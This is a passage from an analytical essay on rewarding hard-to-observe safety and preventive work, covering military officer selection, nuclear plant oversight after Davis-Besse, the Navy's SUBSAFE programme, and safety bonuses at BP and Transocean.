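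The army's personnel branch objected that it could not give every officer a combat posting, so the proposal would penalise officers for where it had sent them. Bakshi had little sympathy for this objection. His case also assumes that combat performance is objective and easy to measure, which the submarine captains' records and Wagstaff's results both contradict. Counter-insurgency may also be a poor guide to how an officer would handle a war between states. The proposal would still make boards consider how hard an officer's posting had been.

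### The US Army's Command Assessment Program

The US Army tried to learn more about its officers without waiting for combat. Battalion command largely determines who can later become a colonel or a general. Each year, a board of 25 senior leaders had been reading the files of nearly 1,000 candidates for battalion command, spending little more than a minute on each (Military Times' *How the Army picks battalion commanders could get a major overhaul*, 2019). A former officer calculated that superiors' key comments averaged 18 words per evaluation, or about 90 words across five evaluations (Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*).

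In the summer of 2019 the Army piloted a two-day assessment of lieutenant colonels on its list of alternates for command. Military Times reported 23 participants, while the U.S. Army (2019) reported 27. The officers took fitness, writing and cognitive tests, led a team through practical problems and spent an hour with a psychologist. Six generals then questioned each candidate from behind a screen, using anonymous summaries of the test results, and voted on whether the candidate was ready for command.

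The Army also surveyed people who had worked with each candidate. Candidates had previously been able to choose who commented on them. Under the new system, the U.S. Army later explained, an algorithm randomly picked peers and subordinates who had served with the candidate in the past five years. Boards could have learned from these surveys about preventive work that is missing from superiors' reports.

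In practice, colleagues' opinions counted for little. For colonels and sergeants major, a panel's judgement of job performance still made up half of the final score, according to From the Green Notebook's *The Command Assessment Program Decoded*. The other half was split equally among fitness, writing, speaking, strategic potential and leadership. Feedback from peers and subordinates made up half of the leadership part, so it counted for 5% of the final ranking (Task & Purpose's *Army program that includes peer reviews ahead of command selection*).

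The assessments changed who ranked highest. In the pilot, some candidates moved by as many as eight places. Later, the officer the old board had ranked last of 30 came first in the new assessment. These changes show that the two methods measured different things, but not that the new one was better. The Army said that most candidates were ready for command and that some of the others were "counterproductive or toxic" leaders. Keeping those people out of command would be a real benefit, even if screening them out reveals little about who would fight well. To show that the programme chose better commanders, the Army would have to compare how officers selected by each method performed afterwards, and no such comparison appears to be public.

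The battalion assessment also had trouble attracting candidates. In 2024, 54% of eligible officers opted out, up from an average of about 40% since 2019. Most of those surveyed gave personal or family reasons, so the assessment itself may not have put them off.

The Army's Command Assessment Program grew to nearly 2,000 candidates in the autumn of 2024, and the Army made it permanent in January 2025. Later that year it cancelled the programme and went back to boards that read superiors' reports. To explain the decision, the Army said only that it was in line with a Pentagon review of evaluations and promotions. Army Times (2025) noted that the programme had set out to reduce bias in selection. A supporter replied in Army Times' *Defending the Army's Command Assessment Program* (2025) that it had always been about standards, since superiors may admire an officer whom peers distrust and subordinates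 fear. There is no sign that the Army revived the programme in 2026.

### Wargames and old mistakes

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that colonels and Navy captains up for their first star will take a Joint Warfighter Evaluation, which gives them a military problem and makes them decide under pressure. Stuart Scheller, the adviser in charge, said the existing system contained people who are "very good at navigating their careers" but had no separate way to identify the best battlefield commanders (Military Times' *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026)).

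The format varies by service, according to internal plans that Fox News obtained. About 900 Army colonels would take a written assessment remotely, then a digital wargame. About 308 Navy captains would travel to the Naval War College for three hours of writing and a two-to-three-hour wargame in which an opposing force responds to their moves. The first tests are due between February and June 2027. Scheller said performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion, and the Pentagon has not decided how much the new results will count.

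A wargame lets a board watch candidates make decisions rather than only read reports about them. But a few hours is a small sample, and officers will practise for whatever the evaluators reward, as missile crews did with their monthly tests. The Pentagon plans to study the first year's results before deciding how much influence the evaluation should have. It could learn more by also checking, years later, whether high scorers turned out to be better commanders.

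In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, Hegseth said that minor or honest errors should no longer stay on an officer's record indefinitely, because people who expect a mistake to end their career concentrate on avoiding mistakes. Two cases from the wartime submarine force give his argument some support. Francis Brown ran S-39 aground in 1942, and the crew had to abandon it. Despite calls for a court martial, the Navy gave him another submarine. William Wylie lost command of *Scorpion* after a grounding in 1943 and later won a Silver Star in command of a destroyer.

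But a mistake can also be evidence of carelessness, and such evidence is scarce in peacetime. Deleting the record of a grounding helps a captain who ignored his charts as much as one who took a sensible risk, and a later board could not tell them apart.

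## How nuclear operators and the nuclear navy rate and reward safety

Nuclear power companies have the same difficulty as a peacetime army, because almost none of their managers will ever face a reactor accident. The American industry responded by grading how each plant operates and sharing the grades with the heads of other companies. The US Navy, which has run reactors at sea since the 1950s, puts more effort into choosing its people and keeping technical decisions away from anyone with a schedule to meet.

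### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they agreed to this because another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor, so each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives much the same reason.

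The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, checks whether plants obey federal rules and can fine or close them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) judges plants against standards that it writes with the industry, which are often stricter than the rules. Every US operator belongs to INPO, and members' fees cover most of its annual budget of about $110 million. Operators' chief executives also sit on INPO's board, so they help oversee the organisation that grades their plants.

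INPO has had close ties to the nuclear navy from the start. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. INPO's Jeff Place started out as an enlisted machinist's mate on nuclear submarines, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### Inside a plant evaluation

For most of its history INPO has sent a team to each plant about every two years. Before the visit, the team studies the plant's data. Some members may also watch a refuelling shutdown, when staff have the most work and the most reason to cut corners.

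A team of 15 to 20 people then visits the site. Some work for INPO, and others are operators or engineers on loan from other companies. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a local branch of an electrical workers' union, reports that 20 evaluators spent two weeks at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, following staff from every group as they worked. Evaluators also watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies, which shows them how crews respond to events the plant has never had.

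A visiting maintenance supervisor can recognise a neglected pump and knows which excuses to doubt. At the end of the visit, the team's leaders meet the company's chief executive in private. They describe the plant's strengths and weaknesses, often add impressions of problems that have not yet affected its results, and give the plant a grade.

| Grade | INPO's description in 2007 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Strong, self-critical leadership, no tolerance of complacency, exceptional equipment performance (1 is "excellent") |
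| 3 and 4 | May include low standards among leaders, weak self-criticism, widespread equipment problems and gaps in basic knowledge |
| 5 | A substantially reduced margin of nuclear safety |

By 2007 INPO had not given a rating of 5 for more than a decade. After the visit, INPO issues a written report, the company commits to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked.

The grades grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO gave each of them a set of indicators for their plants. According to INPO, managers wanted to know more precisely how they compared with the standard. A grade lets a chief executive distinguish between two plants with the same accident-free record.

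Staff also gain from taking part. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and staff on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical workforce. Managers who have inspected other plants have experience that other employers can recognise, which may help them show a hiring panel that they are good at preventing incidents.

### What a poor grade costs

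Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed chief executives the latest grade of every plant, by name. None of them wanted to be at the bottom of that list in front of the people who best understood what it meant. The practice continued in some form. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives had to attend a meeting on plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answered to their peers. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, then head of American Electric Power.

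The person embarrassed at these meetings is the one who can approve a larger maintenance budget. Before the *Challenger* disaster, a reliability engineer at NASA had no comparable way to get an administrator's attention.

Poor grades can also cost money. Members let their joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, read INPO's reports, and INPO writes that its evaluations affect what members pay for insurance, but it does not give the amounts. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day, so a manager might gain more by avoiding a few days' shutdown than by earning a better grade.

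If a company ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never done so.

The best-known effect on careers came at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC closed in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without the improvement it wanted. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter, and within months both the company's president and its chief executive had left. Because the NRC had already closed the plant, this case doesn't show that INPO would have removed them on its own. Rees thought that companies listened to INPO partly because they feared what the NRC would do if they didn't.

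### What the secrecy hides

INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential because it believes staff would otherwise stop talking frankly to evaluators. Missile officers at Malmstrom hid their weaknesses because a bad mark could end a career, which suggests that INPO's concern is reasonable. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with a 3 go on to have more dangerous faults than plants with a 1, which is the most important question about the grades. INPO's managers also forecast how each plant will perform over the next six months. These forecasts would be easy to check against the later results, but INPO publishes neither.

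It is also hard to tell whether INPO's grading has become more lenient. In 2007 INPO wrote that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant while its standards rose. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO says the number in the lower categories has fallen substantially. Plants may have improved, but easier grading could also explain the fall.

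Public figures show that plants run much better than they did in the early 1980s, when the typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Automatic shutdowns matter for safety because each one puts demands on protective equipment. INPO deserves some credit, but the NRC also imposed new rules after Three Mile Island, and there was no American nuclear industry without INPO to compare against. Most of the gain is in output, which companies had good reason to pursue anyway.

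### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2002 these arrangements failed at Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, run by FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). The water in its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks, it flashes into steam and leaves behind the acid, which can quickly eat through carbon steel under some conditions. The reactor vessel's domed lid is 6.63 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless-steel lining. One of the metal tubes (nozzles) that pass through the lid had cracked.

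In March 2002, workers had repaired this nozzle and were withdrawing their machine when the nozzle tipped sideways. They investigated and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, had been holding back the reactor's high-pressure water, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun losing cooling water. GAO called this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

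The plant had been giving signs of trouble for years. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a presentation to the NRC, sets them out on a timeline:

| Date | Warning sign | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Mounds of boric acid on the lid | Downgraded the report and closed it after two years and nine months |
| 1998 | Air coolers needed cleaning for the first time since 1992 | Cleaned them repeatedly, but did not investigate the root cause until 2002 |
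| Mid-1999 | Rust particles in radiation-monitor filters | Installed extra filters to remove the rust |
| November 1999 | A laboratory found that the particles probably came from a steam leak | Did not trace them to the lid |
| 2000 | Acid had flowed like lava through openings around the lid | Cleaned the lid incompletely and restarted the reactor |
| 2001 | Filters that used to last a month needed changing every day or two | Kept changing them |

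Staff treated each sign as a nuisance that got in the way of running the plant. FENOC's investigators found that people assumed problems were not serious until someone proved they were. NASA's managers treated the foam strike on *Columbia* the same way. At the start of the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002), Jack Grobe, who led the NRC's oversight panel, said the real cause was that the plant had let the damage go on for years, not the acid or cracked metal.

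The NRC could have stopped the reactor a few months earlier. After several similar plants found cracks, the agency asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. FENOC wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, but then let it run until 16 February 2002.

### Good marks, and pay for production

GAO found that, before the discovery, the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. This made the corrosion harder to find. The NRC's task force concluded that the agency had failed to use the information it already had when assessing the plant.

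Nobody outside the industry can check INPO's grades for those years. INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams probably visited at least twice between the first reports of acid on the lid and the discovery of the hole. They may have missed the problem, or they may have raised it without getting FENOC to act. The published record doesn't show which, and the two failures would need different remedies.

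FENOC's investigators held more than 120 interviews and read about 700 documents. They concluded that from the mid-1990s managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum that regulators required. They also observed that the bonus scheme "rewards production more than safety at senior levels", which gave the managers who could stop the reactor a financial reason to keep it running.

FENOC promised to realign the scheme with safety, but its presentation did not give the old or new proportions. The rest of the plan, which included teaching staff the company's standards and testing them, did not reassure Grobe. He said at the NRC (2002) meeting that employees could pass such a test, but he was still "very concerned" about the bonuses and the disconnect between levels of the organisation. A year later, FENOC presented a safety-culture model that drew on one from the International Atomic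 Energy Agency, in which rewards and sanctions are part of managers' commitment to safety (Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station (2003)).

It is unclear how much harm the bonuses did. The investigators listed them among their further observations, not the root causes. Engineers and inspectors also made serious mistakes, and nothing in the presentation suggests that the bonuses explain those. It would help to compare the bonuses with the pay schemes at plants that found their cracks sooner, but neither the NRC nor FENOC made that comparison in its accounts.

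The plant's own quality-assurance staff had done little better. They warned in 1999 that managers were not finding the causes of repeated faults. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, admitted at the same meeting that senior managers "didn't do much with that". But the quality staff also certified that workers had cleaned the lid thoroughly in 2000, and Myers thought their inspector had obviously never gone to look.

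Davis-Besse once had an independent safety engineering group as well. Before the company disbanded it, managers asked the group whether a modification to the structure above the lid could wait several years. Its members seemed uneasy but agreed. Grobe concluded that even this group had a production focus. Its independence from the managers responsible for output was of little use because its members accepted those managers' priorities.

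### What happened afterwards

FENOC replaced senior managers at the plant and created new posts above them. One of the new executives, Gary Leidich, came from INPO, where he had been executive vice-president (NRC's *Morning Report* (2002)). The reactor stayed shut for about two years. The NRC fined FENOC more than $5 million (NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*), and in 2006 FENOC agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a former contractor (EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006)).

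In a confidential report leaked to the New York Times, INPO warned its members that other plants might also be putting production ahead of safety (Ideastream Public Media (2002)). It told all members to discuss the case with every nuclear manager and supervisor, and to investigate any abnormal condition they couldn't readily explain. In 2005 it added a set of safety culture principles to the standards it uses to evaluate plants.

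These changes came after a repair crew working on a cracked nozzle found the hole by chance. The hole had not caused an accident. If nobody had found it and the lining had continued to hold, managers could have kept collecting production bonuses.

### When safer plants also earn more

After American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. These sales offered a chance to test whether a stronger interest in profit always makes a reactor more dangerous, as Davis-Besse might suggest. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the prices it charged customers, but an independent producer relied on income from the electricity it sold, so every day of lost output cost it money.

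Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change at plants that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose emergency shutdowns fall from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.7 at unsold plants. The fall at unsold plants suggests that shutdowns at the sold plants would have fallen by 0.3 anyway, so the estimated effect of the sale is the remaining 0.2. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

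Hausman found that the plants became safer and generated more electricity after the sales. In a summary for LSE (2014), she reported fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses for workers. She warned that the estimates were noisy because these events are fairly rare.

The improvement may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined the figures for emergency shutdowns, corrected several problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect. Without the data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Two years could matter this much because the yearly totals are small. If 50 sold reactors had 0.7 shutdowns each in a typical year, the total would be 35, and chance alone would often move it up or down by six.

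Neither paper found that plants became less safe after the sales. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner who wants more output has a reason to prevent faults that cause shutdowns. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, producing power and preventing these faults are tasks that hardly compete. The acid on Davis-Besse's lid was different, because the reactor could run with it for years but would have had to stop for a proper inspection. American law also limits what an owner has to pay after a major accident. Hausman's results therefore provide little evidence about whether paying for output makes managers neglect the rarest dangers.

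### How Rickover chose officers

The Navy's approach to safety started with choosing its officers. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme (now called Naval Reactors) from the late 1940s until 1982, personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join and turned many away. The interviews were famously hostile. Rickover wanted to see how candidates behaved under pressure or when they didn't know the answer, which they had good reason to hide in a formal application.

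Rickover's successors still interview candidates, but it is unclear how well the interviews work. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the officers he accepted with those he rejected, and the rejected ones never ran a reactor. An interviewer with so much power can also mistake his own preferences for good judgement.

The long term served by the director of Naval Reactors addresses a problem that interviews can't. Under rules dating from 1982, the director normally serves for eight years, so is likely to still be in the post when any neglected equipment starts to fail.

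Submarine officers also have to pass a Naval Reactors examination before they can become a chief engineer and, later, a captain. They therefore need to learn the reactor thoroughly to be promoted, much as officers who wanted to command a carrier needed to be aviators after the Navy reserved those commands for them.

Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, described this culture to Congress after the loss of *Columbia*. He stressed central authority, clear accountability and everyone's duty to speak up when something seems wrong (Bowman, 2003, *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). Bowman was defending his own organisation, and its staff have not always met that standard. In the 2010s, sailors from a nuclear training unit cheated on an exam in Charleston.

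The Navy nevertheless has an impressive record of well over 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, which by the rule of three makes an annual risk above about 1 in 1,700 per reactor unlikely. But American commercial reactors, under a very different system, have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, so the two records don't show which system is safer. A list of near misses might, but the Navy does not publish one that would allow a comparison with Davis-Besse.

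The Royal Navy's record also weakens the case for copying every part of Rickover's system. It has operated nuclear submarines since 1963 without a known meltdown, even though its captains come from a separate branch from the specialist engineers who look after the reactors. An organisation may need excellent engineers close to the reactor without needing every future commander to be one.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

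On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room. The Navy responded within months by creating SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure a submarine's hull keeps water out and its crew can bring it back to the surface if flooding starts.

SUBSAFE covers only the equipment needed for those two purposes. For each item, the shipyard must produce evidence that the work met the requirements, such as material test results and weld records. If the evidence is missing, the Navy treats the work as uncertified, even if everyone involved remembers doing it properly. Auditors check both the submarine and the organisation that built or repaired it.

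The programme separates three kinds of authority. Programme managers look after cost and schedule, but can't relax a technical requirement to meet a deadline. Technical authorities set the requirements. The head of ship design told Congress that this was his office's role (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). A third organisation checks that the work complies. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, senior managers whose bonuses depended on production could also decide how seriously to take a warning.

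The Navy also holds a yearly training session to remind all employees how *Thresher* was lost, which most of them are too young to remember. Sullivan, who described the session, named complacency as one of his biggest challenges (SpaceNews). The session gives welders and clerks a reason to do tedious work whose benefit they will never see, though nobody appears to have tested whether it changes what they do.

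NASA had studied SUBSAFE before it lost *Columbia*. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report*, published on 20 December 2002, praised the programme's sparing use of waivers, its independent checks and its attention to past failures. *Columbia* was destroyed six weeks later, too soon for any reform to take effect, but NASA's managers must already have had a good example to follow.

### How much SUBSAFE's record proves

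By a common count, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now. Since then it has lost one at sea, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

The drop from 20 losses to one is too large to explain by luck, but SUBSAFE may not have caused it, because submarines changed in many other ways. Many of the earlier losses involved small, primitive boats, and the Navy later had fewer submarines with better hulls and equipment. Comparing *Scorpion* with certified submarines doesn't help much either, because it is a single case and experts still disagree about why it sank.

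The Navy's claim of a perfect record also depends on what counts as a loss. SpaceNews reports that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost to a safety or maintenance problem. This leaves out USS *Miami*, which a shipyard worker set on fire in dry dock in 2012 and the Navy scrapped because repairs would have cost too much. The omission is defensible because arson falls outside SUBSAFE's purpose.

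Paper evidence can also be false. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud for falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Prosecutors counted more than 240 batches of steel with falsified results from 1985 to 2017. No submarine sank as a result. For three decades the Navy relied on certificates that looked complete, and the absence of losses gave it no reason to doubt them.

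### What regulators ask about incentives now

The NRC has paid more attention to safety culture since Davis-Besse. In a 2014 guide written with the industry, it says leaders should make sure that incentives, sanctions and rewards support safety. This at least gives inspectors a legitimate reason to examine bonuses.

However, American operators assess their own safety culture voluntarily, and the NRC does not require routine assessments. At a plant in good standing, inspectors look for a cultural cause only after they have found something wrong. If the same cultural problem persists for 18 months, the NRC may ask the company to assess itself. It expects an assessment by outsiders only at plants with much more serious problems, where it also does its own. The NRC's inspection guidance also treats incentives as a supplementary topic for plants whose performance has already declined.

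Few plants reach that stage. For 2025, the NRC placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which brings extra inspection (Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). A reactor with a bonus scheme like FENOC's could stay in the top category for years if nothing else drew inspectors' attention.

INPO has also reduced its scrutiny of plants that do well. Since 2021 it has alternated large peer reviews, which historically used 18 to 25 experts, with visits by teams that can be as small as four. Weaker plants get larger teams. Between visits, INPO staff study each plant's data, which might reveal a trend that visitors would miss, and send its leaders a summary twice a quarter. Focusing on weaker plants is a sensible way to use limited staff as long as the ratings are right, but Davis-Besse also got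 fewer inspections because of its good reputation.

INPO reports that plants were performing at record levels at the end of 2024, but that automatic shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The industry wants to halve the number of significant events from its 2021 level, counting those caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering. INPO says this is "proving to be challenging".

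## Safety bonuses and deferred pay

The bonuses at Davis-Besse rewarded production more than safety. Replacing them with a bonus for every year without a disaster would not single out careful managers, because disasters are so rare that careless managers would usually receive it too.

### A contract for rare losses

Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) worked out a better contract in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*. They consider a manager who runs a profitable operation that occasionally suffers a very large loss. She can make such losses less likely by putting effort into prevention, but her employer can see only the losses, not the effort. A loss far exceeds what she owns, so she can't pay for the damage. The employer can take away only the pay it has promised her but not yet handed over.

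She will take care only if a disaster would cost her enough. The smallest penalty that works is

penalty = yearly benefit of neglect / yearly increase in risk from neglect

In the two-manager example, carelessness raised the annual risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an increase of 0.009. If neglecting prevention spares the manager effort that she values at $9,000 a year, the penalty for a disaster has to be at least $1 million to deter her. It has to be much larger than the benefit she gets from neglect because neglect so rarely leads to a disaster.

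The employer therefore has to build up a large sum that it can take away. Suppose it starts by promising her future bonuses worth $1 million. She is impatient, so the promise has to grow by 5% a year to keep its value to her, plus $1,000 a year to compensate for the risk of losing it through bad luck. If the employer starts paying when the promise reaches $2 million, she waits nearly 14 years for her first bonus. She then receives about $101,000 a year until a disaster happens.

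| Years without a disaster | Promised bonuses | If a disaster happens now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | The promise falls to zero and the operation closes |
| 8 | $1.5 million | The promise falls to $500,000 and the operation shrinks by half |
| Nearly 14 | $2 million | The promise falls to $1 million, the operation stays the same size and the wait begins again |

The employer shrinks the operation when the manager has too little left to lose. After a disaster in the eighth year, $500,000 is not enough to keep her careful at a full-size plant. At a plant half the size, she gains only half as much from neglect, so $500,000 is enough. Biais and colleagues find that, for the same reason, the employer may need to wait for a long clean record before expanding the operation. The $2 million threshold is invented for this example; in the model, the threshold depends on how impatient the manager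 is and how much the employer would lose by shrinking a profitable business.

Even under this contract, a careless manager would have an 87% chance of reaching her first bonus. The contract deters her only if she understands how much risk her neglect creates and believes that the employer will carry out its threat.

Few organisations could run such a scheme. A plant manager who moves on after three years would never collect anything unless she stayed eligible after leaving, and then she could lose the money through her successor's neglect. Responsibility is also shared. If ten people could each raise the risk by the same amount, each would need $1 million at stake, far more than most supervisors could expect in bonuses. One person's neglect could also cost the other nine their entire bonuses. An employer that has promised to halve a profitable refinery after an accident will be tempted to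 keep it at full size. Biais and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both sides can fully commit in advance.

If employers could observe prevention, they could simply pay for it. Many companies try to do something like this with safety bonuses, but they base the bonuses on low injury rates.

### Injury rates and Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP then set up an outside panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel included Admiral Bowman, the former director of Naval Reactors.

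The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and similar faults, which can cause fires and explosions. BP had concentrated on personal safety and greatly reduced injuries, but it wrongly took the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

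The two kinds of safety need different work. Better handrails prevent falls but do nothing for a corroded pipe. Injuries are frequent enough for a manager to show progress within a year, so a bonus based on them gives her a reason to work on handrails rather than the pipe. This is another case of the multitask problem, but here both tasks count as safety.

The panel also found that BP had not effectively held executives or refinery managers accountable for process safety, and that high turnover among plant managers seemed to have weakened leadership on it. *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014) cites analyses of the disaster that found senior executives' incentives had worked against process safety.

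This evidence doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the explosion. The panel's terms of reference barred it from investigating the accident's specific causes, and it found serious cultural problems at all five refineries, not just the one where the explosion happened. But its criticism of injury rates doesn't depend on what caused the explosion, because a measure dominated by slips and falls would be a poor guide to the risk of explosions at any refinery.

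### Transocean's "best year"

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. In April 2011, Transocean told shareholders that by its own statistics 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". Its executives received two-thirds of their target safety bonus, as Gilbert and Tracy (2011) reported in *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean*.

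Transocean's safety score counted deaths but gave them very little weight, though Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. Transocean (2011) explained the score's two measures in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had questioned the company's safety claim. The first was the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than minor first aid per 200,000 hours worked, with a death counting as one case. The second gave each incident points for how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

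If a company's staff work 36 million hours a year, Transocean's 2010 injury rate of 0.74 would mean about 133 cases. Nine deaths would add 0.05 to that rate, the same as nine cuts that needed stitches. Even if each death counted as a separate 30-point incident, they would add only 1.5 to the severity rate, less than the 2.6 by which Transocean beat its target. The severity scale also stops at 30, even for an event that could kill a whole crew.

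The executives had earned 115% of their target safety bonus under the formula. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying no bonus for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed because of the deaths. This reduced the safety payout to 67.4% of target. Because safety made up only a quarter of the annual bonus, the decision cost each executive about 12% of their total target bonus. Newman's target bonus equalled his $900,000 salary, so he lost about $107,000. In February 2011 the committee raised his salary to $1.1 million, citing market data and executives' progress in their jobs.

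Financial results and the construction of new rigs earned the executives nothing that year. Introducing new business software earned them more than safety did.

The committee had also overridden the formula in the two previous years. It cancelled the safety part of the bonus in 2008 because of fatalities, and the whole bonus in 2009 after deaths in four regions within a short time. After 11 deaths in 2010, it cancelled only half of the safety part. Such discretion can correct a bad formula, but executives could hardly have predicted these decisions.

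The committee could have judged Transocean's executives on preventive work without settling who was to blame. For example, it could have checked how well each rig maintained its blowout preventer, the set of valves that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency. It could have done this in years without deaths too. One possible defence of the smaller cut is that investigators were still working out who was to blame, and Transocean largely blamed BP, which had leased the rig and was in charge of the well.

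Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after the public reaction, the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the families of those killed.

### Better measures and longer waits

*Risky Rewards*, by the sociologists Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen, draws on a study of managers' bonuses at eleven companies in hazardous industries. It found that bonuses for financial results generally outweigh bonuses for safety, often overwhelmingly for top leaders. For example, Newman's salary, annual bonus and share awards for 2010 came to $7.2 million at target, of which the safety bonus was $225,000, or about 3%.

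Maslen and Hopkins (2014) note in *Do incentives work?* that companies have historically left indicators of major-accident risk out of their incentive schemes.

One proposal is to defer bonuses for some years, so that executives have a stake in the company's long-term fortunes. This copies part of the contract for rare losses, but usually over a much shorter period. Banks have used deferral widely since the financial crisis, and in October 2025 British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers from seven years to four. A few years may be long enough for a bad loan to fail, but neglect at a hazardous plant may take far longer to cause a disaster.

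They also propose rewarding people for how well they manage catastrophic risk, using indicators designed for that purpose. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board likewise called on BP's senior executives to use new indicators of safety performance. Some can be leading indicators, which are tracked before any accident happens, such as the number of overdue inspections. Others can count small failures, such as leaks of hazardous material.

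If neglect raises the expected number of leaks by 0.3 a year, then under the penalty formula the manager who gains $9,000 from neglect needs to lose only $30,000 for each leak, instead of $1 million for a disaster. An ordinary bonus can cover $30,000. But the scheme prevents disasters only if the same neglect causes both leaks and disasters, and if managers report the leaks.

The health and safety magazine SHP (2022) described interviews with senior leaders at 27 companies in high-hazard industries. Leaders at 26 of them described harm from safety incentives, particularly unreported incidents. About 85% of the oil and gas companies linked bonuses to safety results, compared with about 20% of those in aviation and nuclear power. The interviews don't show how many incidents went unreported, but bonuses of this kind were least common in two industries that depend heavily on staff admitting mistakes.

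Group bonuses add pressure from colleagues not to report injuries. According to Engineering & Mining Journal's *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information*, four of the five American mines that a federal research institute assessed offered all their miners money or other rewards if nobody reported an injury in a set period, such as a month. At a mine with 200 workers and a $50 reward, a miner who reported a sprained wrist would cost the workforce $10,000.

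Hopkins and Maslen also suggest assessing what senior managers do about major hazards. A board could ask whether a refinery manager had closed a unit when a critical alarm failed, or had approved a delay in repairing the alarm. This would need an informed judge, like INPO's visiting evaluators, but it would reward preventive work directly and would not give anyone a reason to hide an injury.

### Pay and standing for risk officers

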